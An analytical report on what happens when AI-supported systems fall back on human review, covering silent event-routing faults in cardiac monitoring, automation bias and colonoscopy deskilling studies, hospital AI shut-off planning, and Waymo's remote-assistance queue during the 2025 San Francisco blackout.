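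The obvious remedy is to count the events. The service numbers each event when it arrives, and every evening a separate program checks that a technician has reviewed it, that it is still waiting for review, or that the software has set it aside for a recorded reason. Suppose 10,000 events arrive in a day (the numbers from here to the end of the next part are invented). Technicians have reviewed 7,600, another 300 are waiting, and the software has set aside 2,000 as duplicates or noise. That accounts for 9,900, so someone has to look for the other 100. The program should first count events where they enter the system, because the routing software can't count events it missed.

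The count will still balance if the software wrongly sets events aside. To catch this, a technician could read a random sample of those events. If 20 of the 2,000 should have gone to review, a daily sample of 50 has about a 40 percent chance of including at least one. Over a week, the chance rises to 97 percent.

Staff can also test the whole path with known cases. For example, a test patient's monitor transmits a stored recording of third-degree AV block, and an alarm sounds if no technician confirms it within the promised time. The service would need a test for each rhythm and each route, since the fault at Philips affected only some events. It should also repeat the tests after every change to the software or its settings. The recall covers versions 6.5 to 7.4, so the company apparently updated the application at least once without discovering that the step was off.

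A third check counts the events passing through each stage. If a stage that normally handles thousands of events a day suddenly handles none, an alarm is easy to justify. Counting only the total that reaches the technicians would be much less sensitive. Suppose they normally receive 400 possible ventricular tachycardias a day, with random variation of about 20 either way. A loss of 100 a day would be obvious the next morning, but a loss of 20 would look like normal variation. Over 30 days, the smaller loss would add up to 600 events, well outside the normal variation of about 110 for that period, but by then those 600 events would have gone unreviewed. Real numbers also vary with weekends and holidays, so detection would probably take even longer. Counting events separately at each stage avoids much of this problem.

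The program that compares the counts can also crash, in which case staff will hear no alarm and may conclude that all is well. It is safer to have the program send an "all events accounted for" message every evening and to sound the alarm if that message does not arrive. The automatic railway brake worked on the same principle.

### What a late discovery costs

The number of missed events is the rate at which the fault affects them multiplied by the time until somebody detects it:

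missed events = affected events per day × days to detection

At 20 affected events a day, a fault that begins just after one daily check and is found at the next holds back 20 events. A fault that lasts two years, or 730 days, holds back 14,600. The table assumes that each check works and that technicians review the held recordings immediately afterwards.

| When staff find the fault | Events missed by then | Average wait for review |
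|---|---|---|
| After an hour | About 1 | 30 minutes |
| After a day | 20 | 12 hours |
| After a week | 140 | 3.5 days |
| After 30 days | 600 | 15 days |
| After two years | 14,600 | 1 year |

The two-year gap delays 730 times as many events as the daily check, whatever the daily rate. Each event also waits 730 times as long on average, so the total waiting time is more than 500,000 times as long. Longer waits do more harm, though not in strict proportion. A doctor who learns of atrial fibrillation after 12 hours can still start treatment to prevent a stroke, but after a year the patient may already have had one.

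An imperfect check is still worth having. The random sample described above would take two and a half days on average to find the fault, and about 50 events would be missed in that time. If a technician takes an hour to read 50 recordings, two years of daily samples would take 730 hours. The simple count takes almost no work once someone has written the program, so the service could run it every few minutes. That would suit urgent events better, since the brochure promises prescribers notification "in minutes, not hours or weeks".

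### People who wait for the prompt

Research on automation suggests that even experienced staff can't be relied on to notice missing events without such measures. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer's help. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. The volunteers who relied on their instruments alone did better, with a much higher response rate than the aided group.

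Psychologists distinguish omission errors, in which people miss an event because the automation did not point it out, from commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction from the automation. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. They also found that crews of two were as likely as people working alone to miss an event when the automation failed to indicate it. Adding a second technician at the monitoring centre would therefore be a poor substitute for counting events.

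Students in a basic simulator are an imperfect comparison for cardiology technicians, who were also in a worse position because they had no other sign of an event that never reached their screens. The students had instruments that showed what the aid had missed. The comparison fits the prescribers better, because they could talk to the patient. If a patient complains of frequent palpitations and the report shows nothing unusual, the doctor has a reason to ask the monitoring centre for the original recordings, but is less likely to do so when the aid is usually right.

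More recent studies of AI have mostly examined wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

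| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These are commission errors, so the experiment does not measure how often a radiologist would miss a tumour because the AI gave no warning. The suggestions were also simulated, and 12 errors in 40 is far more than a hospital would tolerate. Still, the very experienced readers could see the mammogram and were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, so it would be optimistic to expect doctors to notice an event that a report leaves out.

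### How hospitals report such failures

In the United States, hospitals must report deaths related to medical devices to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*, but it describes the system as passive and warns that many events go unreported. Incident reporting there and under the EU's AI Act depends on somebody first suspecting the technology, and people have little reason to suspect it when it fails silently.

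ECRI, an American nonprofit that tests medical devices, runs a second channel, the Problem Reporting Network, which has taken confidential reports of faulty medical technology since 1972. On 25 August 2026, ECRI (2026) extended the network to errors, malfunctions and near misses that involve AI. ECRI's experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a wider danger, they warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. ECRI made the change because no central body for healthcare tracks how often AI tools give wrong or misleading outputs, or how often those outputs reach patients.

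Reports of near misses are particularly useful for finding silent failures. A hospital that discovers after one day that 20 recordings never reached reviewers will probably have no injury to report, but another hospital with the same software may have the same fault and no daily check. A good report would include when the failure began, how staff discovered it and how many cases it affected, so that others know what to look for.

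ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31 percent had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34 percent had not and 35 percent were unsure. Nine percent reported an AI error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to give a reliable national rate, and respondents asked about incorrect outputs could easily overlook cases where an expected output never appeared. The large share who were unsure suggests that many organisations lack a dependable way to detect such errors.

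The FDA has since hired ECRI to look for problems more actively. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on 3 December 2026. It will analyse 12 months of data on how AI-enabled devices perform in hospitals and publish the results in an online monitoring tool. ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI-enabled devices, so the project will probably cover only a fraction of them at first.

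In the meantime, ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, advises buyers of AI devices to work out how they would notice a failure and to decide who may switch a device off, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Noticing a failure is harder when the reviewers work for the supplier, as they do at Philips, because the hospital cannot inspect their queue. But its contract could require the supplier to report daily how many events it received from the hospital's patients, how many its technicians reviewed and what happened to the rest.

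## Colonoscopy without the AI: how well doctors work after getting used to it

Counting events can show that every case reaches a reviewer, but defaulting to human review also requires reviewers who are good at the work without the AI. A study of colonoscopy in Poland gives some reason to doubt that doctors who did the work for years before the tool arrived will still be good at it without the tool. Hospitals tend to assume they will be, because of that earlier experience.

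In a colonoscopy, a doctor (an endoscopist) passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for growths. Some of these, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and removing them prevents it. AI tools mark suspected growths on the live video. If the tool is down, the doctor can carry on without the marks.

The standard measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, probably because the rate reflects how carefully a doctor inspects the bowel. The rate is fairly crude, since a patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one.

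Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. As part of a larger trial, the tool was then automatically on for some days and off for others. They compared roughly the three months before and after the introduction, excluding the first 100 examinations at each centre while doctors got used to the tool. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

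| Period | AI | Examinations | With an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before routine AI | Off | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Without the AI, the adenoma detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). That would mean doctors found an adenoma in about 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients.

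If one of these centres used its doctors' results from before the tool arrived to estimate the effect of an outage, it would expect them to find adenomas in 31 more patients per 1,000 without the AI than with it. Using their recent results without the AI, it would expect 29 fewer. The recent difference between results with and without the AI could be due to chance, but the centre would be wrong to plan with figures from 2021 if its doctors no longer work as they did then.

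### Other reasons for the fall

The unaided examinations before and after the AI was introduced involved different patients, so something besides the AI may have changed. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity for people on their waiting lists, who may have had fewer adenomas than the earlier patients. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, but the doctors weren't necessarily busier, since the screening examinations had stopped.

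After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma without the AI were still 31 percent lower after its introduction than before. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, and more were sedated, both of which should have raised the detection rate. The researchers did not know why 37 percent of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. They also had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of the looking, so they could not check whether the doctors had begun to hurry.

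The detection rate with the AI switched on was also lower than expected. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that such tools raise the rate by about 8 points, which would have brought it to around 36 percent here. Instead it was 25.3 percent, lower than the doctors had managed on their own a few months earlier. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would also explain some of the fall without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated the benefit, because the doctors in them had already got used to AI and did worse than usual without it. Data from a centre that never introduced the tool would have helped to decide between these explanations, but the study included no such centre.

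The size of the fall also varied a great deal from centre to centre.

| Centre | Without AI, before | Without AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Centres 1 and 3 started highest and fell furthest. Their larger falls could be due to regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good three months to be followed by a more ordinary three, whatever happens in between. Regression to the mean is a weaker explanation for a fall at all four centres.

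It is also unclear how much the missed adenomas mattered. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063 against 0.062), and eight cancers in the later group against six in the earlier one. These numbers are too small to rule out a real loss, but the doctors may have mainly overlooked small growths.

### Lost skill or lost attention

A comment published with the study called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling", according to Healthcare in Europe (2025). But in their reply to letters about the study, the researchers Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe it as hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

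If the effect is real, it may not be deskilling in the usual sense. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of lung specialists, defines deskilling as the loss of a clinician's existing skills because automation leaves less independent practice. The Polish doctors still did 47 percent of their examinations without AI, and the period lasted about three months. It's hard to believe that someone with 27 years' experience would forget how to recognise an adenoma that quickly.

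A change in attention seems more likely. In an experiment that both the researchers and their critics cite, endoscopists moved their eyes less when an AI tool was running. In one of the letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov argue that doctors come to look for the tool's marks instead of for polyps. They also worry about serrated polyps, flat growths that are harder to see, which the study left out of its detection rate. The researchers agree that the effect could be larger for these because finding them takes more mental effort.

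In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that doctors may practise detection less, but don't think this is necessarily harmful. If a tool reliably points out growths, a doctor can spend more time exposing every part of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They think practising less becomes unsafe when hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong.

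Hospitals planning for outages need to know whether doctors have lost skill or attention, because lost skill takes retraining. Attention might return within a morning, or after a reminder that the AI isn't marking the screen that day, though the Polish doctors could already see that the tool was off.

### Longer studies from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. (Mori is also an author of the Polish study.) The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory result.

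| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the AI was gone, neither group's performance differed significantly from where it had started. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often than before, five more often, and two about as often, roughly what one would expect from chance.

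This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the data are still compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. These doctors also got no measurable help from the tool, so they had little reason to rely on it. The inexperienced doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could hide a loss, and three of them did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase.

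Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI when they were tested, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any effect of getting used to the AI may therefore fade once doctors stop using it for good. If so, the Polish result is the better guide to what happens when a tool fails for a day, while the Norwegian result applies to a hospital that drops the tool permanently.

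In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists at one centre for three years and found that their performance without AI did not decline. Doctors who already had high detection rates even improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an October 2025 editorial about the study, calls the result robust but notes that developers of the tool were among the study's authors. The editorial also says that the Polish fall occurred mainly among less experienced doctors, which is wrong because the Polish study included only experienced ones. Over three years, doctors could improve for other reasons, which could again hide a loss of skill.

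*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter published in February, points out that in the Japanese data, doctors found large adenomas and cancers significantly more often without the AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the tool draws doctors' attention away from dangerous growths and toward trivial ones. The researchers matched the two groups of patients but did not assign them at random, so the patients examined without AI may have been sicker. But if the letter is right, the detection rate is a poor measure of how an outage affects patients, and some might be better off during one.

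There is even less evidence on trainees. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than conventionally trained ones, but the study compared only six endoscopists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence of deskilling in medicine.

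### Radiologists and people who lose a chatbot

Radiology has produced several reader studies in 2026, but they mostly concern AI that gives wrong advice. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a study of 60 mammograms in which radiologists working alone had 32 percent higher sensitivity than those using AI when the AI had missed a cancer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a Milan study in which six radiologists each read 200 mammograms, first alone and then with AI, and often followed the AI when it was wrong. Neither study retested the radiologists without the AI afterward, so they do not show how well radiologists used to AI read without it.

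*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) is more useful for planning. It reanalyses data on radiologists and finds that those who were less accurate on their own tended to gain more from AI. Their accuracy would presumably fall the most in an outage, even if their own skill has not changed. A department that has to reassign work during an outage could give the hardest cases to the radiologists who read best unaided, if it knows who they are.

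The clearest evidence that using AI can make people perform worse without it comes from outside medicine. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants worked with a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone.

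| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In the original experiment, the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants could pass this test only if they had a chatbot. When the researchers improved the design by using a test taken before anyone had AI, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

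In that experiment, 61 percent of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, against 76 percent for those who had asked for hints. Since people chose how to use the chatbot, this doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the lower score. But it fits the idea that a tool that marks the spot for a doctor is riskier for the doctor's unaided performance than one that makes the doctor look first.

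The participants used the AI for 10 to 15 minutes, took the test immediately afterwards, and lost nothing by giving up. An endoscopist can't skip a colonoscopy that is under way, but can examine the last stretch of bowel slightly less carefully. Nobody knows whether the effect lasts an hour or grows over years.

Aviation has studied this problem for longer. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), research on pilots suggests that automation leaves manual skills largely intact but weakens the ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. The Polish researchers cite another aviation study, which found that manual flying did get worse. If the first finding also applies to hospitals, a nurse whose triage tool fails may still take a pulse well but be slow to decide who needs a doctor first.

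### Planning for the switch-off

*The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that hospitals have begun to plan how to shut off an AI tool before they start using it. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends that the team introducing a tool also write down what will replace it in daily work, so that patients still get care when it goes offline. For colonoscopy, the plan could be to continue without the tool and record that it was off, since a patient who has already emptied their bowels would gain little from a postponement. For a tool that sorts a thousand messages a day, the plan has to include staff and working hours to do the sorting.

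Someone also needs the authority to use the switch. At Duke Health in North Carolina, each AI tool has a clinical owner and a model owner, who are responsible for its use and help investigate safety problems that staff report. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to appoint an internal technical owner even for a tool bought from a vendor, and to reassign the responsibility when that person changes jobs, because otherwise the plan can easily end up naming someone who has left.

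Hospitals already prepare for ordinary computer outages with downtime drills, in which staff practise working on paper. CRICO's *EHR Downtime*, guidelines for the loss of electronic health records, calls for every clinician to take part in drills held at varied times and places. Drills held only on weekday mornings would leave out the night shift, which has the fewest people to help. ECRI's *When healthcare systems go dark* warns that unfamiliar manual procedures make errors and fatigue more likely. Staff who have barely practised these procedures could have to rely on them for weeks, since hospitals should be ready to do without life-saving technology for four weeks or longer, according to Chief Healthcare Executive (2026).

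These drills only partly prepare staff for losing an AI tool, because everyone notices when the records system goes down, but an AI tool can fail without anyone noticing. Hospitals therefore also need unannounced drills in which only the AI is off.

Regular practice without AI is meant to maintain doctors' skills. Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the tool switched off, and Levartovsky and Kopylov want such sessions for trainees in particular. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for sonographers, makes a similar recommendation for ultrasound but acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in that field.

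The Polish centres were already doing what this proposal recommends, on a far larger scale than any hospital is likely to schedule, and their detection rate still fell. Either the fall had another cause or unaided days alone don't prevent it. Using those days to give doctors feedback, such as their detection rate without AI, may help, but this is a guess.

### "There are not enough humans"

Some hospital leaders doubt that people can serve as the safeguard. Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine said at a conference in April 2026 that humans are "terrible at vigilance" over algorithms and that there are too few of them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*. Luis Taveras of Jefferson Health described an AI that searches old brain scans for signs of disease and finds more patients than the team can handle.

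They were talking about AI that is working, and the two halves of the objection apply differently to outages. Poor vigilance is mainly a problem while the tool is running, or when it has failed and nobody has noticed, as with the students in the flight simulator who missed events their aid did not report. Once a doctor knows that the tool is off, they no longer have to monitor it and can just examine the patient.

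The shortage of people is the harder problem, and its size depends on what the AI had been doing. An endoscopist is in the room with or without AI, so an outage creates no extra work. If the tool had replaced staff, as a triage tool might, the hospital needs people it no longer employs, and the remaining staff can be overwhelmed as quickly as the remote staff of a driverless taxi service were. Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care advises calculating, before introducing a new tool, how many more specialists it will require. Hospitals could also calculate how many more staff they would need if the tool stopped working.

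Most of these measures rest on expert judgement.

| Measure | Who recommends or uses it | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Shut-off plan with replacement procedure | Joyce and colleagues | None given |
| Named owners for each tool | Joyce and colleagues; in use at Duke Health | No results reported |
| Downtime drills | CRICO | No comparison of error rates with and without drills |
| Regular work without AI | Van de Sande and colleagues | Indirect and mixed: detection fell in Poland despite it |
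| Separate audits with and without AI | Van de Sande and colleagues | Can reveal a fall, as in Poland; untested as a way to prevent one |

Of these, the audit is the easiest to start, because endoscopy centres already record what their doctors find, but it is slow. A centre would need about 820 unaided examinations in each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. A single doctor who does 100 examinations could score anywhere from 20 to 37 percent by luck alone, so the audit would have to pool results from many doctors, either within one hospital or across several. Hospitals could answer the question about practice at the same time by randomly assigning some doctors to regular days without AI, then comparing how both groups do when the tool is switched off for everyone.

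## Driverless taxis that stop and ask a person: the San Francisco blackout

Unlike an endoscopist, who is already with the patient when an AI tool fails, a driverless taxi has nobody on board who can take over. When its software can't resolve a situation, it sends a request to remote staff. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, uses this human review default. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights in nearly a third of San Francisco. The remote staff received more requests than they could answer, and some taxis got stuck at intersections. Nothing suggests that the staff had lost any skill.

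### A question at a dark traffic light

Waymo's cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns. Sometimes the software also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to go. The car then waits for an answer, according to the company's filing of 30 January to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which authorises driverless passenger services in the state (Waymo, 2026). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement from the week of the blackout, explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and that they worked in smaller outages.

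Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo and the driverless-truck company Aurora (2026), how their remote staff work. Waymo replied that its remote workers give the car advice and do not steer it. Each request goes to an available worker with the right training, and the answer takes seconds on average. The car usually resolves the question itself before the answer arrives.

In February 2026, about 70 of these workers were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Waymo has not published how many were working during the blackout. The 70 also serve cars in other cities, so San Francisco would not have had all of them.

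### The evening of 20 December

The times below come from Waymo's filing and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation that caused the power cut and have to move a Waymo car out of the way |
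| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters are sent to another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of the crews |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
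| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of Waymo cars in the way than at any other time that day |

Waymo reports that its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic lights in the first few hours. This doesn't necessarily contradict the firefighters, because the car at the substation may have stopped for another reason. The company attributes the later surge to the number of dark intersections and how cautiously its software handled them. Night had also just fallen, which may have made the intersections harder to judge, though Waymo has not given this as a cause.

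The surge also overwhelmed Waymo's hotline for emergency services. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The dispatchers were taking about 40 percent more emergency calls than on an average day. There had been a warning six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers had to call the hotline five times and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

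### What the 1,593 stops include

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area without power. Over the day, the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. The average car made almost two of these stops, so SFCTA, the county's transport authority, overcounts the cars when it describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

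More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the others, someone had to retrieve the car, which the city says happened at least 63 times. A Waymo spokesman told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026) that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two more. According to the city's records, first responders moved at least four.

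The 96 percent figure counts a car that waited 40 minutes before driving on the same as one that waited two, so it doesn't show that the stops were short. San Francisco has asked for the length and location of each stop, but Waymo treats this information as confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in early January the company declined to give the CPUC even the total. It disclosed the number three weeks later.

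Waymo objects that many of the stops may have been unrelated to dark traffic lights, because the total includes cars held up by congestion, erratic drivers or another stationary vehicle. This is fair, since some of these stops would have happened on any Saturday, but the stationary vehicle could also have been a Waymo car waiting for an answer. The city received 42 separate reports about driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. People are probably quicker to report a stuck car in an emergency, so stops may not have risen sevenfold, but this is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Seven of the 42 reports concerned cars blocking public transport, and one bus or tram was delayed by 41 minutes.

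### How one cause can stop hundreds of cars

The default had worked for isolated requests for help because one car's request is normally unrelated to another's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 800 cars each send two requests an hour and a remote worker needs 30 seconds to answer one. On average, about 13 workers are busy. More than 25 will very rarely be busy by chance, so a team of 30 looks more than large enough.

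When the power fails, each car comes to 20 dark traffic lights an hour and asks for confirmation at a quarter of them, which adds five questions per car each hour. The team would need about 45 people to answer without delay, but it still has 30, who can answer 3,600 questions an hour.

Unlike the clinic's backlog of messages, which kept growing throughout the outage, the queue of questions from the taxis levels off, because a waiting car can't ask another question. It stops growing when 514 cars are moving and 286 are waiting. The moving cars then ask 3,600 questions an hour, which is the most the workers can answer. At that point, each question takes more than four minutes to reach a worker, and over a third of the fleet is standing at intersections.

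| Situation | Workers | Cars standing still for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 30 | About 13 |
| Blackout, cars ask at one dark light in four | 30 | About 286 |
| Blackout, cars ask at one dark light in four | 40 | About 114 |
| Blackout, cars ask at one dark light in 20 | 30 | About 20 |

The real situation was probably worse than this model in one respect, because stationary cars block each other. A resident quoted by Fortune (2025) saw five Waymo cars crowding the intersection outside his flat. Smith, a legal scholar, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that someone may have to free particular cars before others can move. If the workers take the oldest request first, they may help a car at the back of a jam while the one at the front is still waiting. Smith also suspects that some companies manage their queues badly, making delays longer than a staff shortage alone would.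 He was speculating about Waymo, which has not published how it ordered the requests that evening.

Waymo had prepared for the loss of a remote staff centre. It has four, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and if one goes down, the others take over its work. In the blackout, however, the staff were available and the number of questions rose. Waymo plans staffing from the number of requests it expects, based on city, time of day and projected trips, and this forecast will be too low if it assumes that the traffic lights work.

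Better software can make this problem worse. Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars request help less often per mile than they used to, and that it will adjust its staffing accordingly. If it employs fewer people because the cars need less help on ordinary days, it will have fewer available when one event leaves hundreds of cars needing help at once.

### Waiting in the road

The cars' default also relied on the assumption that a stationary car is safe. This may be true for the passengers, but a car that blocks an ambulance in an intersection endangers other people. Smith argues that stopping in a live traffic lane should not count as a minimal risk condition, the engineers' term for a safe state.

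If Waymo's cars lose contact with the remote staff, they can look for a suitable place and pull over. On 20 December, however, the connection was apparently working and only the answer was late. A car that has a default for a lost connection also needs one for a slow reply, because in both cases it has no answer to act on.

Aurora has a broader rule for its trucks. If a remote worker doesn't respond, for whatever reason, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, watches how busy its remote staff are and offers fewer cars when they have too much to do. This tackles the problem before the cars start to queue. Neither company gave the senator any evidence of how its rule performs in a large outage.

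Waymo could program its cars to pull over after waiting for, say, two minutes. This would probably have helped in the blackout, but a car that moves to a safer place can hurt someone on the way. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi stopped, then drove on and dragged her 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). It would have been much safer for the taxi to stay where it was, but Cruise later told federal regulators that the car had misjudged the collision and was trying to pull over out of traffic.

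Designers therefore can't make either stopping or pulling over the default for every situation. After a collision, the car needs good evidence that nobody is underneath or beside it before it moves. After waiting four minutes at a dark traffic light, it has much more reason to clear the intersection, but several hundred cars may be looking for kerb space at the same time.

### Fewer questions and more people to answer them

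Waymo's filing describes two technical fixes. An alert now warns staff if requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Waymo can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often.

The alert gives managers more time, but people still have to answer the cars' questions. If it had gone off at 5 p.m., Waymo might have suspended the service almost an hour earlier. That would have helped only partly, because after a suspension the cars still have to finish their trips and cross more dark intersections on the way to a depot. This is probably one reason why reports to the city peaked after the suspension.

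The blackout flag can let the cars ask fewer questions without making them reckless. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one traffic light in 1,000 is dark on a normal day, and that glare or a passing lorry makes the car mistake one working light in 1,000 for a dark one. A light that looks dark is about equally likely to be dark or working, so it makes sense for the car to ask a person. In an area where nine lights out of ten have no power, a light that looks dark is working in only about one case in 9,000, so the car no longer needs a person to confirm that the light is out.

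But if the flag stays on after the power returns, every light that looks dark is actually working, and a car relying on the flag could treat a red light as a four-way stop. Waymo should give the flag an expiry time, or remove it street by street as the lights come back. Power companies' forecasts may be a poor guide for setting the expiry time, since The Voice of San Francisco reports that the utility's estimates for restoring power on 20 December were too optimistic.

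The flag also doesn't help a car judge whether an impatient driver is about to cut in front of it. Waymo wants its cars to cross dark intersections "more decisively", which means accepting some risk that a remote worker might have prevented. No one has publicly measured this risk. Waymo has pointed out that its cars crossed 7,000 dark intersections without incident, but the true crash rate could still be as high as one in 2,300 crossings. (When there are no crashes, the usual upper limit, with 95 percent confidence, is 3 divided by the number of crossings.) At that rate, a similar day would have about three crashes. A person had also confirmed an unknown share of the crossings, so they don't show how safely the cars cross without asking.

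Remote workers also make mistakes, so less is lost when cars ask them less often. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the companies' replies, describes a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Federal investigators found that the car had relied on wrong information from a remote worker. *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026) argues that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. To judge the change, Waymo would have to compare crossings with and without a remote worker's confirmation at similar intersections.

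How often a car should ask for confirmation also depends on how busy the staff are. On a quiet night, asking delays few people, and even a small reduction in the risk of a crash is probably worth the delay. If 285 other cars are waiting, the same question can block an intersection for several minutes. A company could let its cars ask less often as the queue grows, but they would then take more risks when the streets are most chaotic. The company should test that rule and get the regulator's agreement before an emergency.

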